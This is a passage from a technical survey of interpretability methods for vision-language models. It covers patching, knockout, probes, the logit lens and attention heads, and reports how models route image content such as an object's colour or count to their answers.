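| Qwen2-VL-7B | 28 | 12.3 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Mistral 3.1-24B | 40 | 13.1 | 15.6 | 2.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36 | 14.1 | 17.4 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 48 | 22.0 | 26.4 | 4.4 |

The figure for LLaVA-1.5-7B falls within layers 6 to 20, the range found by skipping and zeroing the image. Bhutani and colleagues also ran a knockout that cuts all later tokens off from the image from a given layer upwards, and looked for the depth at which the model no longer needed the connection. In LLaVA that depth was 10.1, almost the same as in the swap. In Gemma it was about four layers lower than in the swap on one benchmark, but about the same on another.

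The group of tokens after the image includes the final token, so these numbers show at what depth content leaves the image tokens, but not whether it goes directly to the final token or through the other text tokens first.

A small share of the image tokens carries most of the effect. Bhutani and colleagues ranked the tokens by how much each one's change in state should favour the correct answer $a$, which they estimated from the gradient of its log-probability:

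$$r_i = \left(h_i^{\text{clear}} - h_i^{\text{degraded}}\right) \cdot \nabla_{h_i^{\text{degraded}}} \log p(a)$$

They then restored the tokens in that order. At the output of LLaVA's projector, restoring 11 of the 576 image tokens recovered half as much as restoring all of them. In random order, it took about 127 tokens to recover the same amount.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used patching on the question closest to the bus example, what colour an object is. They showed nine models pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana, and replaced the states at one layer with those from a picture in the usual colour. They chose the layer for each model using the logit lens. Swapping the states of all tokens changed 60–84% of answers from the pictured colour to the usual one. Swapping only the image tokens preserved 70–101% of that effect. Swapping only the text tokens changed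 0–2% of answers, and swapping only the final token changed 0–1%.

They conclude that final-token swaps don't work on vision-language models because visual information is spread over many tokens. But the model computes its answer only from the final token's state after the last layer, so swapping that state has to transfer the whole answer. The low figure more likely means that the colour had not yet reached the final token at the layer they chose. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues, who patched safety verdicts, found that final-token swaps took effect abruptly at later layers. The near-zero result for text tokens fits the direct pathway, but a test at one layer can't rule out that the query tokens pick up the colour later.

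### The spare copy in the query tokens

The direct pathway dominates recognition, but the query tokens also hold the answer. Salazar and colleagues showed this by giving Qwen3-VL-4B an image of random noise and replacing the query tokens' states, in every layer, with those from a run on the real picture, so that the final token could get the answer only from the query tokens. With shapes, the model answered every question correctly. With photographs, it answered 81.9% of recognition questions, 94.9% of relation questions and 95.8% of localisation questions correctly. When they used a black image instead of noise, recognition rose to 91.7%.

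The copied states came from an undisturbed run, so the query tokens hold information about the object even when the model doesn't rely on it. The model answers from the query tokens when the image tokens hold only noise, but from the image tokens when they hold a different object.

The restoration score and accuracy disagreed sharply in one case, the noise test for localisation with shapes, where the restoration score was 0.08 and accuracy was 100%. The model ranked "center", which is not a valid answer, first in 399 of 400 cases, so the probability of the right word stayed low. Accuracy counted only the four valid words, and the right one always ranked first among them. The unmodified model also ranked "center" first for 184 of the 400 pictures.

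Salazar and colleagues then used attention knockout to block each connection in all layers. The table shows the percentage-point change in Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on photographs.

| Question | Unmodified accuracy | Final token can't attend to image | Query tokens can't attend to image | Final token can't attend to query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 97.9% | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Relations | 85.1% | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
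| Localisation | 55.7% | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

Cutting the direct pathway had almost no effect, even on recognition, which normally depends on it. The model used the copy in the query tokens instead. With shapes, the change was zero for all three kinds of question. The average for relations hides one exception, a 9.6-point drop in accuracy on a set of computer-generated scenes.

The fallback in the other direction is weaker. When the query tokens couldn't attend to the image, accuracy on relation questions fell from the usual 85% to about 50%. The model gets 26% with no image, so some of the image content could evidently still reach the final token directly.

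The last column is puzzling because relation questions depend on the query tokens, yet blocking the final token from them lowered performance by only 1.5 points. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the content may travel through the formatting tokens, which they didn't block, or that the model may switch to the direct pathway. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, by contrast, blocking the query tokens from attending to the image cut shape-recognition accuracy from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no image. Blocking the final token from the image lowered it by only half a percentage point. If the direct pathway normally carries the shape's identity in LLaVA, as the swaps indicate, it should still have worked when the query tokens were blocked. Perhaps LLaVA's final token can only find the right image tokens with help from query tokens that have already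 attended to the image. Either way, a pathway that a model normally uses may still depend on the other one.

### Why the knockout studies disagreed

These results explain most of the conflict between the two 2024 knockout studies. Neo and colleagues asked LLaVA open questions about what an object is, and recognition questions like these use the direct pathway. The model kept two thirds of its performance when that pathway was blocked, which makes sense if the query tokens held a copy of the object information.

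Half of the question types that Zhang and colleagues used list the possible answers, which moves recognition towards the text. Other types compare two objects, which is probably closer to answering relation questions than to recognition. They saw direct flow from the image to the final token in only one type, which includes questions such as "In which part of the image is the dog?" That question asks for a location without listing answers, and localisation can take either pathway.

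Their evidence against a direct pathway was also weaker than it looked, because Salazar and colleagues found that the same knockout had just as little effect on questions where swaps show that the direct pathway dominates. *What's in the Image?* (2024) blocked the generated words from attending to the image, so visual information could reach them only through the query tokens. Salazar and colleagues cite it as showing that the query tokens hold enough information to describe a picture, but the model may not usually rely on them this way when nothing is blocked.

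### Limits, and the order of the tests

Salazar and colleagues tested only answers that can be identified by their first token. To get closer to longer replies, they supplied the start of the model's answer ("The dog is located at the") and repeated the swaps at the next word. The pathways stayed the same, but the model might use them differently from one word to the next when it writes a caption or a chain of reasoning.

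They also swapped whole groups of tokens, so the results don't identify which attention heads or feed-forward steps move the content. To test individual components, *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds strong random noise to all image tokens at the first layer, restores one component at a time to its clean value, and measures how much of the logit difference returns. However, Heimersheim and Nanda warn that results can depend heavily on how much noise is added, and they recommend paired inputs instead.

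All three model families in the study put image tokens in the same sequence as the text, so the results don't cover models that supply the image through cross-attention layers.

Salazar and colleagues recommend combining three tests. Paired swaps come first, because they show which pathway the model uses when nothing is blocked. Attention knockout then shows whether the model needs that pathway. Finally, replacing the image with noise and restoring the query tokens shows whether the text-mediated pathway is enough without the image.

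## Decoding hidden states with probes and the logit lens: information that is present but not used

Swapping states shows which tokens the answer depends on at each layer, but not what those tokens contain. Researchers find that out by decoding the hidden states, either with a trained probe or with the logit lens, which reuses the model's own output step. Both methods read the states without changing the run, so they can find the colour of the bus in hidden states where it has no effect on the answer.

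### Training a probe at every layer

To find the layers at which the image tokens contain the colour of the bus, a researcher needs several hundred labelled photographs. At one layer, she averages the hidden states of the bus patches into a single vector $x$ per photograph, then fits a classifier that gives a probability for each colour:

$$\hat y = \text{softmax}(Wx + b)$$

Training changes only the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$, not the vision-language model. Each row of $W$ is a direction for one colour, and the score for "blue" grows as $x$ moves further along the "blue" direction. She tests this linear probe on held-out photographs, then trains a new one for the next layer. The result is a curve of accuracy against depth.

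Many studies report AUC (area under the curve) instead of accuracy. Given one blue bus and one bus of another colour, the AUC is the probability that the probe scores the blue one higher for "blue". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Hidden-state norms vary across layers, which can distort comparisons between them. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) therefore rescales each dimension to the same mean and variance before fitting the probe, using only the training data. It evaluates the probe with five-fold cross-validation, stratified by answer.

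A linear probe can miss information that isn't encoded linearly, so a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent. A small neural network used as a probe can detect more, but it may also compute a fact that the model itself never computed.

### What else can produce a good score

Near-duplicate images are a common problem because, if they fall on both sides of the train-test split, the probe can identify the image instead of decoding its colour. Zhou and colleagues grouped their images by a code computed from the image content to keep near-duplicates on the same side, and trained each probe from five random starting points.

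Luck is harder to notice, especially when a study reports the best of many probes. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) trained probes on diagrams of five labelled nodes joined by arrows. For each layer, they report the accuracy at the best patch position. Their test sets for two-way questions, such as which way an arrow points, have 200 images. A probe that has learned nothing gets 50% of these right on average, but the best of 300 such probes, if independent, would get about 60%. To measure this effect, a researcher can shuffle the labels among the images and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of the best position. The resulting accuracy comes only from luck or memorising.

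A probe can also reach high accuracy by solving an easier task than the intended one. In a pilot, Yoshida and colleagues found that a probe for "What colour is node A?" was nearly perfect at certain patches because it predicted whatever colour was in the patch, whether or not that colour belonged to node A. They fixed this by adding diagrams without node A and a "not present" label.

*Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability* (2026) reports that a linear probe can recover an object's usual colour even from greyscale pictures. A probe that predicts "yellow" from photographs of ordinary bananas may therefore be detecting the banana rather than its colour. Testing the probe on recoloured pictures distinguishes the two cases.

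None of these controls shows that the model uses the fact. To test this, a researcher can remove the probe's "blue" direction from the hidden states and see whether the answer changes. She also removes a random direction of the same size for comparison, because any disturbance does some damage. Only the difference between the two effects is evidence about "blue".

### The logit lens and its blind spots

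The logit lens needs no training. For a hidden state $h_\ell$ from layer $\ell$, with the model's final rescaling step $\text{LN}$ and its output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, it is

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_{\text{out}}\,\text{LN}(h_\ell)$$

The vocabulary has separate entries for "blue", "Blue" and versions with a leading space, so a researcher comparing "blue" with "yellow" has to decide which tokens count as "blue". Nooralahzadeh and colleagues took the highest logit among six forms. In BLIP-2, one of the models they tested, this changed the seen colour's average rank in the vocabulary from 170 to 2.8.

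The logit lens detects content only if it is already in the format that the output step uses. Early layers don't use that format, as Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, so the lens can't detect content in the layers where the model first combines image and text. A low logit for "blue" at layer 5 is weak evidence that the colour is absent.

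The logit lens can also be misleading on image tokens in late layers. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), the lens returned commas and words like "a" and "in" for patches at layers 26 to 28. After a component that the patches shared with text was removed, it returned "bench" and "refrigerator". The output step also predicts the next token, not the current one, so in *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), a patch containing the printed word "couch" could produce "potato".

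### What image tokens look like along the way

Krojer and colleagues compared image tokens with the hidden states of words, a better reference than the output matrix. They ran about three million image captions through the language model as plain text and stored the words' hidden states at eight layers. For each image token, they then found the five stored words with the most similar states. A token on a clock tower might match "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". GPT-5 judged whether any of the five words fitted the patch or the image, and its judgments agreed substantially with human ones.

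Across 15 models and all tested layers, 68% of image tokens had a fitting description, compared with 24% using the logit lens and 32% using comparison with the model's input word vectors. Image tokens at the input of the language model mostly resembled text states from layer 8 or 16, rather than the first layers. Text states were stored only for layers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and two near the end, so the matching layer is approximate, but it agrees with what Fan and colleagues inferred from the length of the vectors.

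Venhoff and colleagues seem to contradict this. They connected a vision encoder to Gemma-2-2B, kept Gemma's weights fixed, and used a sparse autoencoder to break each image token's state into features. The autoencoder is a network trained to describe the language model's own states as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Image tokens fitted this dictionary only from about layer 18 of 26, or 69% of the way through.

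The two studies' results differ partly because they made different comparisons. Venhoff and colleagues compared an image token at layer 2 with text features from layer 2, while Krojer and colleagues allowed a match with any stored layer. In the first comparison, an image token that resembles mid-layer text when it enters the model would fit badly at layer 2 and well at the middle layers. This doesn't explain why the fit came as late as layer 18. The studies also used different models and connectors.

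If image tokens arrive nearly finished, later layers may add little to them. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) tested this in Qwen2-VL-2B, which has 28 layers, by copying the image tokens' states from layers 2–4 into layers 25–27. The resulting change in output probabilities, measured by KL divergence (0 means no change), was about 0.01 for image tokens and 11.36 for text tokens. In PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers, the values were 0.20 and 34.23. They conclude that image tokens hardly change as they pass through the model.

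The late layers may have stopped reading the image tokens. In the larger Qwen2-VL-7B, which also has 28 layers, the swaps by Bhutani and colleagues indicated that this reading ends at about layer 14. If the 2B version is similar, almost anything could replace the image tokens' states at layer 25 without consequence, and a run with another picture's states would have shown this. The comparison with text is also uneven, because the text group includes the final token, so the copying erases the nearly finished answer. The PaliGemma result for middle layers is more informative. Early image states copied there produced a moderate divergence of 0.89, so they were a usable but imperfect substitute at a depth where the model probably still reads the image tokens.

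### A decodable fact can be a leftover

Yoshida and colleagues ran probes and a causal test on the same states and showed how much the results can differ. In Qwen3-VL-8B, probe accuracy on the image tokens barely changed from the first decoder layer to the last. They then replaced the state of every patch where the probe beat chance with an average state, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from replacing the same number of random patches.

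| Replaced at language-model layer | Extra loss, node shape | Extra loss, edge colour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.0 points | 28.8 points |
| 18 | 10.4 points | 30.7 points |
| 35 | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |

A probe can still read the node's shape from the image tokens at layer 35, but by then the model no longer depends on those tokens for its answer. The model stops depending on them at an earlier layer for node shape than for edge colour.

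*MicroLens* (2026) reports a similar case in a text-only model, for questions that need an intermediate fact, such as the state that contains Dallas. At the token "Dallas", a lens can decode "Texas" from layer 7 onwards, and replacing it there with another word changed the answer in 92–98% of cases. In later layers, the lens decodes "Texas" equally well at the last token, but replacing it there had almost no effect.

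Other facts seem to be decodable without the model ever using them. Yoshida and colleagues could decode the direction of an arrow from Qwen3-VL-8B's hidden states, but the model answered questions about that direction with only 53.9% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Their causal test can't help here, because accuracy this close to chance has little room to fall.

### The layer where blue overtakes yellow

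Nooralahzadeh and colleagues asked ten models for the colour of the object in 493 pictures like the blue banana, where the seen colour differs from the expected one. At each layer, they applied the logit lens to the final token and compared the logits of the two colours. The crossover is the first layer where the seen colour's logit is higher and remains higher at the next layer.

| Model | Decoder layers | Average crossover layer | Relative depth | Seen colour ahead after the last layer |
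|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus-Pro | 30 | 10.8 | 36% | 91% |
| LLaVA-Next | 32 | 12.7 | 40% | 82% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 13.5 | 42% | 91% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 28 | 16.8 | 60% | 96% |
| BLIP-2 | 32 | 19.9 | 62% | 92% |
| InternVL2-8B | 32 | 21.2 | 66% | 58% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 28 | 19.8 | 71% | 75% |
| InternVL2-26B | 48 | 17.7 | 37% | 87% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40 | 20.6 | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 80 | 45.6 | 57% | 96% |

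An early crossover doesn't make a model more reliable. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL2-8B cross over at similar depths, but the seen colour wins in 96% of pictures for LLaVA-OneVision and 58% for InternVL2-8B. A picture where the seen colour never takes the lead has no crossover, so the average crossover depth describes InternVL2-8B less well than the other models.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report that crossovers come at a smaller fraction of network depth in larger models. The crossover moves from 66% of depth at 8B parameters to 37% at 26B in InternVL2, and from 71% at 7B to 57% at 72B in Qwen2-VL. In LLaVA-1.5 it moves later, from 42% to 52%, and three pairs are too few to establish a trend. Counted in layers, the Qwen2-VL crossover also moves later, from about layer 20 to about layer 46.

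The figures also depend on the question. When the conflict was about which of two objects is bigger, the crossover was at 55% in InternVL2-8B and 64% in Qwen2-VL-7B. These size results are shaky, because replacing "bigger" with "smaller" reduced agreement to around 50%, which suggests that the models were partly reacting to keywords. The colour results were steadier, with three of the smaller models keeping the same winner about 94% of the time across eight phrasings of the question.

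To find out why models sometimes answer with the expected colour instead of the one in the picture, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues trained linear probes at ten depths in the seven smaller models. The probes' AUC was above 0.86 in every model a tenth of the way through, and about 0.99 or higher by the middle. The probes gave the pictured colour about the same probability whether the model answered correctly or not. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, the average was 0.653 for successes and 0.650 for failures. The distance between the hidden states for the blue and the yellow banana was also similar in both groups. The researchers conclude that the models encode the pictured colour but fail to use it in their answers.

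The evidence against a failure of perception is good but incomplete. They say in their limitations section that probes trained on specific colour labels would be a more targeted test, so their probes may have picked up something correlated with the colour. They also found that the gap between the two logits after the last layer predicts a model's success rate (a rank correlation of 0.85), while the strength of the encoding does not (0.20). The 0.85 correlation is less impressive than it looks, because they define success by which of those two logits is higher.

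### Why swapping the final token at the crossover changes nothing

The crossover occurs in the final token's state, but when Nooralahzadeh and colleagues swapped only that state, 0–1% of answers flipped, compared with 60–84% when they swapped the states of all tokens together.

The likely reason is the layer they chose. In their worked examples, they swapped at layer 12 in LLaVA-1.5, 18 in Qwen2-VL and 19 in InternVL2, each about two layers before the average crossover. By then, the final token had received only part of the colour information, and the rest was still in the image tokens.

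In a toy model of this effect, the lead of "blue" over "yellow" at the final token is −4 after layer 9, and each of layers 10 to 25 adds 1 if the image tokens show blue or subtracts 1 if they show yellow. With a blue banana, the lead turns positive at layer 14 and ends at +12. Now suppose the final token's state after layer 12 is replaced with the one from a yellow banana, where the lead is −7. The image tokens still show blue, so the remaining 13 layers raise the lead to +6 and the model answers "blue". If the swap comes after layer 20 instead, the lead starts from −15, the remaining five layers can't make it positive, and the model answers "yellow". The model also answers "yellow" if the states of all tokens are replaced after layer 12, because the image tokens then show yellow too.

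Final-token swaps do work at greater depths. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection of recoloured pictures but kept the picture fixed and changed the question, asking either what colour the strawberry is "here" or what colour a strawberry is "usually". Swapping the final token's state between the two runs carried over the answer. Most of the effect built up over a window of 7 to 16 layers that began 52–76% of the way through the network, depending on the model. When asked for the usual colour of a recoloured object, the five models answered correctly in only 18–56% of cases, mostly because they gave the colour in the picture instead.

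Some models may also not choose the colour at the final token of the prompt. In InternVL2-8B and LLaVA-Next, the seen colour ranked between 69th and 559th in the vocabulary after the last layer, so these models were probably about to start with a different word, such as "The". They would then produce the colour a few words later, with the new tokens attending to the image, and a swap at the end of the prompt would have little effect at any layer. If so, the crossover in these two models is between two words that were both unlikely to come next.

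The crossover is a poor place to intervene. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried to improve InternVL2-8B by adding a vector that pushes hidden states towards the seen colour. This corrected a net 3.4% of answers at layer 3, but 0.3% or less near the crossover.

### The three-legged ostrich

Zhou and colleagues studied the same kind of failure with counts instead of colours. They used 197 pairs of pictures, each with a normal and an edited version, such as an ostrich with two legs and one with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 cases, it gave the same answer after the edit.

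They trained a probe, a small neural network, at every layer to read a count from 1 to 9 off the final token, using about 20,000 ordinary photographs for which the model had given the correct count. They applied these probes to the edited pictures where the model had given the usual count. In 49.8% of these cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model, a probe with over 90% accuracy on held-out photographs gave the true count a probability above one half at some intermediate layer. In later layers, the usual count became more probable than the true one.

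These shares are probably too high, since a case is included if it qualifies at just one of many layers, and the probes were trained on photographs unlike the edited pictures. Still, a probe that guessed among nine counts would rarely assign the correct one a probability above one half. The true count often seems to reach the final token in some form, but the model gives a different answer.

Zhou and colleagues next tested at what depth the count decoded by the probe starts to affect the model's output. For each pair, they measured how far the edit moved the probe's reading towards the true count and how far it moved the output. The two shifts were only weakly related in layers 12 to 23 but strongly related from layer 24 onwards. The relationship became consistently positive 71% of the way through the 3B model, 59% through the 7B model and 77% through a LLaVA model.

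They also swapped the final token's state from the edited picture into the normal run of the 3B model. This shifted the output towards the edited count by 0.067 logits just before layer 27, 0.223 just after it, and 0.301 at the end. Nearly all of the jump across layer 27, about three quarters of the way through the model, came from its attention step. The full shift is still small, which is why the answer rarely changed.

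*Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) reports a similar late reversal, seen with the logit lens, on a task where the model judges which dot a line would hit. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the correct answer, "1", led in the middle layers, and "5" replaced it between about layers 45 and 63 of 64. The lead of "1" may be partly because it is a common default digit, and each condition had only ten trials.

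Ordinary benchmarks can hide such failures. Zhou and colleagues blurred the images of twelve benchmarks in seven steps until object outlines disappeared. Between 29% and 48% of answers, depending on the model, stayed the same at every step. On RePOPE, a set of yes/no questions about objects, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% at the strongest blur, but 93.3% of the answers that never changed were correct.

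### How many errors have the evidence inside them

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, tried to measure the share of errors in which the evidence was present in the model's hidden states but not used. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. Their probe, which builds on the logit lens, checks whether the correct value, such as "red", ranks above the other colours at the patches inside the object's bounding box. A classifier then combines these scores across all layers.

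Since no probe is perfect, they derived limits on the true share. Let $\mu$ be the share of errors with the evidence present, $d$ the share that the probe flags, $s$ its hit rate when the evidence is present, and $f$ its false-alarm rate when it is absent. Then

$$d = \mu s + (1-\mu) f$$

$\mu$ is at most $d/s$ because $f$ can't be below 0, and at least $1 - (1-d)/(1-f)$ because $s$ can't be above 1. Veikherman and colleagues estimated $s$ and $f$ from altered photographs because neither can be observed directly. Highlighting the object gives a conservative estimate of $s$, and blurring or covering it gives a conservative estimate of $1-f$. If the probe flags 84% of errors and finds nothing in 70% of the blurred photographs, the lower limit on $\mu$ is $1 - 0.16/0.70$, or about 77%.

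The evidence was present in an estimated 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, with lower limits of 77.5% and 61.0%. These limits hold only if the altered photographs are conservative stand-ins. The probe also has an advantage over the model because the researchers give it the object's location, so some of these errors may come from the model attending to the wrong part of the picture.

The layer at which the evidence became readable varied with both the model and the attribute. To check the diagnosis, Veikherman and colleagues increased the model's attention to the object's region. This corrected errors with detected evidence twice as often as errors without it, so at least some errors occurred because the model did not attend enough to the right patches.

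## Attention heads that fetch image content, in short answers and longer replies

Swaps and knockouts can show that "blue" reaches the final token over layers 17 to 20, but not which part of those layers brings it there. Within a layer, only the attention heads move information between tokens, so researchers have to test the heads to find which ones fetch the colour of the bus.

### Attention weight is half of a head's contribution

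Every head has its own matrices, so it computes its own attention weights and copies its own kind of content. The layer adds up what its heads collect. With $H$ heads, the attention step becomes

$$\tilde h_i = h_i + \sum_{m=1}^{H}\sum_j a^{(m)}_{ij}\,V^{(m)} h_j$$

Here $a^{(m)}_{ij}$ is the weight that head $m$ gives to token $j$, and $V^{(m)}$ determines what the head copies from that token. Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers with 32 heads each, for a total of 1,152.

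An attention map shows a head's weights as a heat map over the picture, but what the head fetches also depends on the vectors it copies. A head whose map lights up on the bus may therefore contribute little to an answer about the bus's colour. Suppose one head puts 60% of its weight on the bus patches, and $V^{(m)}$ turns their states into vectors of length 0.1. Those patches add at most 0.06 to the final token's state. Another head that puts only 5% of its weight there but copies vectors of length 10 can add 0.5.

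Even a large contribution from a head may be irrelevant to the question or duplicate what another head provides. Because attention weights must sum to one, a head still attends somewhere when no token is useful to it, often to a few uninformative tokens (attention sinks). Researchers therefore ablate a head, which removes its contribution, or replace its output with the output from a paired run, and check whether the answer changes.

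### Heads that cover for one another

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph in one word. They ablated a head by replacing the image keys and values it reads with averages from 100 other photographs. Ablating one head at a time had very little effect. In 80% of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the image's contribution to the answer's logit.

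They suspected that the remaining heads were making up for the missing one, so they ablated heads in bulk. For each photograph, they switched off a random 75% of all heads, recorded the logit of the answer, and repeated this 10,000 times with different random choices. They then fitted a linear model to the results:

$$\hat\pi(x) = b + \sum_n \theta_n x_n$$

Here $x_n$ is 1 if head $n$ was on and 0 if it was off. The logit $\pi$ is rescaled so that it is 1 with every head on and 0 with every head off, and $\theta_n$ estimates how much head $n$ contributes. On combinations not used for fitting, this sum explained 77–92% of the variance on average, depending on the model. The method takes a lot of compute, about 0.8 GPU-hours per photograph for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

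Starting with all heads off, switching on the top-ranked heads by $\theta$ first restored 80% of the logit with fewer heads than ranking by attention weight or by single-head ablation. Bringing the logit down to 20% required switching off many more heads, and the gap widened in larger models. So the models have spare heads that can supply the object's name, and larger models have more of them.

The important heads were mostly in the middle and later layers. Their contributions did not correlate significantly with their attention weight on the image. In the LLaVA models, some early heads attended strongly to the image but contributed almost nothing, which fits the earlier finding that LLaVA-1.5 loses little performance when the image skips its first six layers.

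### Where the content lands, and where it comes from

Kim and colleagues also tested which text tokens receive the image content. They kept only the top-ranked heads and blocked the image from one text token at a time. The logit fell when they blocked the image from the final token or from pieces of the role label that announces the assistant's turn, while the words of the question received almost no image content. When only the final token and these role-label pieces had access to the image, LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 98% of the logit, and the other nine models kept 82–99%.

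This fits Salazar and colleagues' suggestion that the content in relation questions may travel through the formatting tokens, which include the role label. The evidence is indirect, though, because naming the main object is a recognition question, and the query tokens may have held a copy supplied by heads that Kim and colleagues had switched off.

They ran the same regression on the image tokens of the LLaVA models. Only some of the patches on the object mattered, along with a few in the background, possibly because the vision encoder stores information about the whole picture there. Attention predicted a patch's contribution better this time, with a correlation of 0.70 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. But their attention weights already took into account the measured effect of each head and text token. An attention map may therefore show fairly well which patches matter once a causal test has picked out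 the heads, but much less well before that. Even with this adjustment, many patches with high attention weights made no difference.

### Twenty heads that a model can't do without

Text-only models have a small set of retrieval heads, which copy a fact from a long prompt into the answer. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, looked for the equivalent in eleven vision-language models by asking them to draw a box around a described object. They scored each head by how strongly it attended from the answer tokens to the image patches inside the correct box. They then masked the 20 highest-scoring heads, about 2% of the total.

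Masking the selected heads lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while masking 20 random heads did little. The masked models still wrote well-formed bounding boxes, but in the wrong places. The same heads also mattered for questions about attributes, counting and visual mathematics. Five to ten examples were enough to find nearly the same set of heads as 200 examples.

These results appear to conflict with those of Kim and colleagues, who found attention uninformative and no single head important, but the two groups measured attention differently. Kim and colleagues averaged each head's weight on the whole image over all the text tokens. Park and colleagues counted only weight on the right region, from the tokens where the answer appears. When Park and colleagues scored heads from the question's tokens instead, masking the selected heads hurt performance much less. This is a reason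 for caution about *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026), which selects heads by their attention from the question to marked evidence in long inputs.

Masking 20 heads at once removes heads that could have compensated for one another. A bounding box also requires an exact position, and a model probably has fewer alternative ways to retrieve that than the name of the main object.

### Describing a picture without looking at it

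Some answers are only a bounding box or a single word, but people also ask for descriptions, lists and explanations that run to hundreds of tokens. Each new token can attend to the image again.

*What's in the Image?* was an early test of this, in 2024, on InternVL2-76B. The model described 80 photographs, first normally and then with some connections blocked, and a second language model compared the objects in the two descriptions. The score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In one example, the normal description mentioned a pigeon, a bagel and a plastic spoon, and the blocked one mentioned only the pigeon, so precision was 1, recall was 1/3 and F1 was 0.5. The second model's comparisons were inconsistent, so even a description that blocking barely changed scored only about 0.8.

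When the generated tokens could not attend to the image in any layer, F1 was 0.4. The model could still name the main objects and their rough arrangement from what the prompt's text tokens had collected, but it left out details such as the bagel and invented others, such as a black cap. Blocking the prompt's text tokens from attending to the image instead reduced F1 to zero, although the generated tokens could still attend to every patch. The output was an apology for being unable to describe images.

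The zero is weaker evidence than it looks. The experiment grouped tokens as image, query or generated, so the last prompt token counted as a query token. The model predicts the first word of the reply at that token, and here it did so without any image content. A reply that opens with an apology is unlikely to become a description, whatever information the later tokens could access. The role label also counted as query text, so the 0.4 doesn't show that the words "describe the image" hold a summary of the picture.

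When the model could access the image only in layers 20 to 40, a quarter of the network, it scored 0.75–0.81, about as well as it did unmodified.

### How a model works through a list

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, traced the steps in between, mainly in Qwen3-VL-8B. Each of their images is a strip of panels, and each panel contains a shape with a letter inside it. The simplest question is "What is the letter inside the star?" The prompt ends with "Answer:", so the colon is the final token.

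The researchers built pairs of runs in which each possible result of a swap leads to a different letter. Suppose run A asks about a star in panel 3, which contains K. Run B asks about a heart in panel 1, which contains T. Panel 3 of B's picture contains M. The researchers copy a state from A into B. If B still answers T, the state had no effect. If it answers K, the state carried the letter itself. If it answers M, the state carried the location, "panel 3", and the model then read the letter from that panel in B's picture.

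Swapping the colon's whole state had no effect up to layer 20. From layer 23 to layer 29 the swapped state carried the star's location, and from layer 30 it carried the letter inside the star. So for about seven layers, the final token's state determines the answer without containing it. The readout depth measured with such swaps should therefore depend on how the paired pictures differ. It should be about layer 23 if the star's location differs, and about layer 30 if only the letter does.

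Three groups of heads fetch image content. The last column gives the share of answers that switched to the other panel when the researchers swapped the outputs of the binding heads, the values read by the relay heads or the queries of the gaze heads. The share was close to zero for matched sets of random heads.

| Heads | Acting at | Layers | What they do | Answers moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 binding heads | the word "star" | 15–21 | match the word to a panel | 85.9% |
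| 16 relay heads | the colon | mostly 19–23 | bring the location to the colon | 87.5% |
| 32 gaze heads | the colon | 19–34 | read the letter at that location | 74.0% |

An earlier study ranked gaze heads by where they attended while a model described comic panels. When the top 100 of those heads read another picture's content, the answer changed to that picture's letter in 50.0% of cases, compared with 93.7% for the 32 heads chosen for their effect in patching. Part of the difference may come from the task, since the comic panels involved much more than letters. Gandikota and colleagues found partly different heads when they used shapes or drawn objects instead of letters, and some heads are known to specialise in printed text.

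The list task asks for the letter inside each heart, and the model writes something like "K, U, E". To choose the next letter, the model has to know how far through the list it is, and it recomputes this at every comma. It can't simply update a running record from one answer to the next, because a token can use what an earlier token computed at layer 20 only from layer 21 onwards. The record would move up at least one layer per answer and run out of layers after about 16 answers in this model.

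To find out how the model tracks its progress through a list, the researchers took the state at the last comma of a run that had listed letters from panels 2 and 4. They copied it into a run that had written nothing and had hearts in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6. If the state held a count ("two done"), it would lead to the third heart, in panel 3. A set ("panels 2 and 4 done") would lead to panel 1, and a position ("done up to panel 4") to panel 6. When copied at layers 13 to 18, the state mostly led to panel 3, so the comma held a count at those layers. At layer 20, it led to panel 6 in 98.4% of cases, as expected for a position.

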